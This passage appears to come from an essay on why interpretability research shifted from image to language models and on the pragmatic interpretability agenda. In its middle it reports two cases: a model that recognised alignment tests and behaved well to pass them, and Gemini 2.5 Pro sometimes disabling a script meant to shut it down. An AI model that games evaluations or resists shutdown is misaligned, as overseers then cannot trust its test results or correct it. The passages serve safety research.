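Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget things. They were better at revealing things nobody was looking for, such as features that fire on people or places the model can recall facts about. The team concluded that SAEs are useful for exploration, but that researchers who already know what to look for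 should build a dataset to study it.

Efforts to explain whole networks had run into other problems. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the remaining error showed no sign of disappearing. Networks can also compensate when a researcher removes a part, which makes it hard to tell what that part did. Many of the behaviours that now matter involve long reasoning and repeated tool use, which add steps that the usual methods don't handle.

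The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with recognizing a test, and when they subtracted it while the model worked, the measured rate rose to about 8 per cent.

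The best version of that direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them. Nanda (2025) used the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue that researchers should test their work on objective tasks. The DeepMind team acknowledges that if the direction also contained concepts related to bad behaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened.

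In another case, the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

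### How the team chooses projects now

A focused project starts with what the team calls a North Star, a problem on the way to safe advanced AI, such as finding the hidden goals of future systems. The researchers then choose a proxy task they can attempt on a current model. For hidden goals, that could be an auditing game with a planted goal. The task is good enough if success would convince them they were closer to solving the original problem.

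They try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt and reading the model's reasoning, and develop a new technique only when those fail. They also look for problems where experience with a model's internals gives researchers an advantage over others in safety. They judge progress by whether they do better on the task, even if their explanation of the model is incomplete.

A proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a test but still miss a model that lies strategically. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend checking regularly whether the task still tracks the problem it stands for.

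Researchers can also start from curiosity, but the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. If they have no task to test it on by the end of the period they set, they can extend that period once. The test should examine the model's behaviour, not only its features. For example, finding that an intervention makes a model blackmail someone more often is stronger evidence than finding a feature whose examples look like tests.

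The post doesn't discuss image models, but its standards give some idea of how an image project would fare. The team doesn't consider toy models or GPT-2 small good places to start exploring, because their quirks may not appear in frontier models, but it will still support such work if someone makes a convincing case for it. InceptionV1 is even less like a frontier agent, so a project on it would presumably need at least as strong a case. Under these rules, the months-long curve detector study would have needed a task to continue.

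One commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues thought that rules like these steer people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. The team partly agrees and wants some of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven research, but it expects too many people to choose it anyway because they enjoy it.

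### Did researchers follow the risk?

If concern about risk explains the move, researchers should have chosen the models that looked most dangerous, given that reason at the time, and moved again when other models came to look more dangerous. The documents largely fit this explanation. Olah gave risk as the reason for studying large models in 2021, and Elhage and colleagues mentioned harmful surprises in models already in use. Google DeepMind's change in 2025 and Anthropic's new priorities in 2026 both brought interpretability research closer to the models that seemed most worrying.

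Concern about risk explains the change to language better than it explains the choice of tiny models for a first project. Nobody was worried about a two-layer network without ordinary neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied it because they hoped the lessons would apply to large models. People give the same kind of justification for studying InceptionV1, but Elhage and colleagues expected a closer match because large language models are also transformers and the team had already seen similar attention heads in them.

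It also isn't clear why the argument had to lead to language models rather than to large models of every kind. Olah's examples came from language models because those were the large models that seemed worrying at the time. If image generators had seemed as dangerous, the same reasoning would have applied to them.

### Did the field follow a few people?

If a few people's job changes mattered most, the research should have changed when they moved, and the colleagues they left behind should have continued their existing work for a while. The author lists support the first prediction. Olah was the only one of the Circuits thread's nine authors who also co-wrote the 2021 transformer paper, which had 25 authors. Cammarata, Goh and Voss appear in its acknowledgements.

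Olah's change of employer can't fully explain the shift to language models. By 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI was also examining neurons in a language model, so people at two competing laboratories had ended up studying the same kind of model. Olah's move may have determined who made the shift first and which methods they took with them.

A few people also strongly influenced later researchers. Elhage and colleagues released videos and exercises alongside their paper. Nanda, the second author, later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which supervised projects in MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. The four MATS projects that Smith and colleagues describe in their post, three supervised by their own team and one by Lindsey, are all about language models. But they chose these projects to illustrate a way of working, so we can't infer from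 them what share of MATS projects were about images.

Another commenter on the Smith post blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah for the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability. The commenter had doubted the approach for years and had left it out of a 2021 list of open safety problems, so the criticism wasn't just hindsight. But it is a criticism of the approach as a whole. Admiration for Olah would have drawn people to image models before 2021 and to language models afterwards, and it doesn't explain why he switched from one to the other.

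### Did researchers go where the tools were?

Tool availability can't explain the original move, because in 2021 the better public tools were for image models. OpenAI's Microscope website let anyone look up a neuron in a standard image model and see what activated it. Researchers could share links to the exact neuron they were discussing. Olah's CVPR slides also mention several free software libraries for the main techniques. For transformers, Anthropic's researchers had to write much of what they needed, including PySvelte for interactive graphics and Garcon for examining the insides of large models.

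Tools better explain why people stayed with language. Joseph and colleagues list the free software that language researchers had by 2025, including TransformerLens for tracing circuits, SAELens for training and analysing SAEs, and Gemma Scope, a collection of trained SAEs for a Google model. They knew of no open toolkit besides their own specifically for mechanistic work on vision. A student who wanted results within a few months had a good reason to choose language, whatever they thought about risk.

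Joseph and colleagues say only that the shortage "partially" explains why vision work fell behind. Their first results suggest that a researcher who copied the usual settings from language could get poor results on images even with good software. An SAE for GPT-2 small typically uses 12 to 74 features per token, but theirs for the image model CLIP used more than 500 per patch. When they limited the number to 64 or 128, they still found features with mixed meanings.

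The difference shrinks over a whole input. CLIP divides a picture into about 50 patches, so at 500 active features per patch, a picture has roughly 25,000. GPT-2 small takes up to 1,024 tokens at once, so at 12 to 74 active features per token, a full input has between 12,000 and 76,000. Joseph and colleagues consider this one of several possible explanations. Another is that SAE training methods suit language better. If they do, vision researchers also lacked methods designed for images, and ready-made software wouldn't have been enough.

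If tools were the main obstacle, vision work should have grown after the toolkit appeared in 2025. The documents include no count of vision papers before and after its release, so this prediction is untested.

### Money and fashion

Funding made the language research possible, but it doesn't explain the choice of language models over image models. If funding had driven the change, money for language research should have arrived first, ideally at a funder's request. In May 2021, seven months before the transformer paper, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million. But the announcement that Matuschak quotes describes a company that would build reliable general AI systems, not a grant to study language models rather than image models.

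A company that sells language models also has commercial reasons to understand them. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over competitors, especially with customers who need explanations for decisions. He was describing plans, so this is weak evidence about motives in 2021. The DeepMind team raised and denied a similar suspicion, that it had changed direction to prove its worth to Google. It said it had a lot of freedom to pursue what it thought best, and that people outside AI companies had argued for much the same approach. Employees would probably deny such pressure whether or not it existed, but the outside support makes their denial somewhat more credible.

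Fashion is easier to find in the choice of methods. Smith and colleagues admit that interpretability researchers, including themselves, are biased towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. They thought SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the work the field had put into them. The label for their new approach, pragmatic interpretability, caught on quickly. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) appeared about two weeks after their post and lists it as a separate research agenda, though the listing doesn't show how many people had changed what they were doing.

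None of this shows whether fashion drew people from images to language. Answering that would require knowing what newcomers chose to work on each year and why. The documents contain no count of interpretability papers by type of model, no breakdown of funders' calls for proposals, and no record of how the topics of mentoring projects changed. Even the DeepMind team found it "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people were working on ambitious reverse-engineering, which is a narrower question about a field the team knows well.

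Of the four explanations for the original move, concern about risk has the best support, because the people who moved gave it as their reason at the time. The group was small, which helps explain how quickly the change happened. Tools came later and probably reinforced it. There is too little evidence on funding and fashion to say how much either contributed. The causes are also hard to separate, because people who were worried about large language models founded a company to train them, then hired colleagues and wrote tools and teaching materials for studying them.

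### The other vision researchers

Many people study image models without any interest in using them as stand-ins for language models. The abstract for *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models*, a 2026 CVPR tutorial, starts by saying that people use deep learning where mistakes have serious consequences, and need to know whether they can trust it. The tutorial covers individual neurons and circuits, ways of testing whether an explanation is faithful to the network, and models designed to be interpretable, for instance by reasoning through named concepts. The organisers mention debugging, editing and safety auditing as practical uses.

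These reasons didn't depend on what Anthropic or Google DeepMind decided. If a hospital uses a network to read scans, someone should find out how it works, even if nothing about it applies to a language agent. Academic researchers also had their own conferences, so they didn't need Distill. They kept publishing while the best-known alignment teams were working on language, and their work included tests of visual explanations on human participants from 2020 to 2026.

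Mechanistic work on vision may have been growing. Joseph and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had recently been "gaining traction", and they presented their toolkit at a CVPR workshop devoted to the subject. They had copied TransformerLens's naming and interface so that people could switch easily between language and vision. Alignment researchers had left the field, but researchers who started with language were now supplying it with methods.

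The two communities overlap. Lee Sharkey co-authored the toolkit paper and was first author on the 2025 agenda on open problems, whose co-authors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and several universities. Vision interpretability may have declined in alignment-motivated research but not in computer vision.

Academics already test whether explanations of neurons hold up, but they have little reason to try a method on images and then on a language agent. The number of people studying image models is therefore little help in judging how neglected this second kind of work is.
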